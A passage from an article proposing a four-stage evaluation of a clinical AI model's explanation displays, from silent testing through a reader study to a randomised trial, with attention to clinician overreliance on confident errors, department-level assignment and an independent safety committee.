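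### From silent testing to a randomised trial

No single study could measure all of this, and some of the early questions can be answered without putting anyone at risk. A hospital could proceed in four stages.

1. **Silent testing.** The model runs on ordinary cases, and the software stores each recommendation, its confidence and its explanation without showing them to anyone. Researchers compare the recommendations with the eventual diagnoses to check calibration, choose a threshold and count the confident errors in each group of patients. If 2% of cases are confident errors, 5,000 cases would yield about 100 for use in the next stages.
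2. **A small test of the explanations.** A few clinicians look at right and wrong recommendations under normal time pressure. If the explanations don't help them tell the two apart, no rule for displaying them will help much with overreliance, and the developers should improve the explanations first.
3. **A reader study.** Several hundred clinicians read old cases with known diagnoses in the five arms. This is the place to measure reliance on confident errors, because a mistake can't hurt anyone.
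4. **A randomised trial in practice.** Researchers compare the most promising displays for at least several months, with some clinicians starting or stopping partway through if there are enough of them.

The live trial probably can't keep all five arms. Depending on the software and the country, denying clinicians access to explanations may be legally doubtful, so each arm should keep a button for opening them. The trial would then compare explanations that are always shown, explanations shown only on request, and explanations that open automatically when the model is uncertain and on request otherwise.

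Researchers may also have to assign displays to whole departments instead of individual clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi's analysis assumes that one clinician's decisions don't depend on which display another has, but radiologists who share a reading room talk to each other, and one who has learned that a missing explanation means high confidence will probably tell the others. Assigning by department separates the trial arms but requires more clinicians, since colleagues tend to make similar decisions.

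The software should keep recording its confidence and which cases would have triggered an explanation in every arm, so that researchers can compare the same kinds of cases throughout. An independent committee should review the software's confident errors as diagnoses come in and be able to stop an arm in which clinicians follow too many of them. The researchers need to set that limit before the first patient enrolls, using the rates from the reader study.
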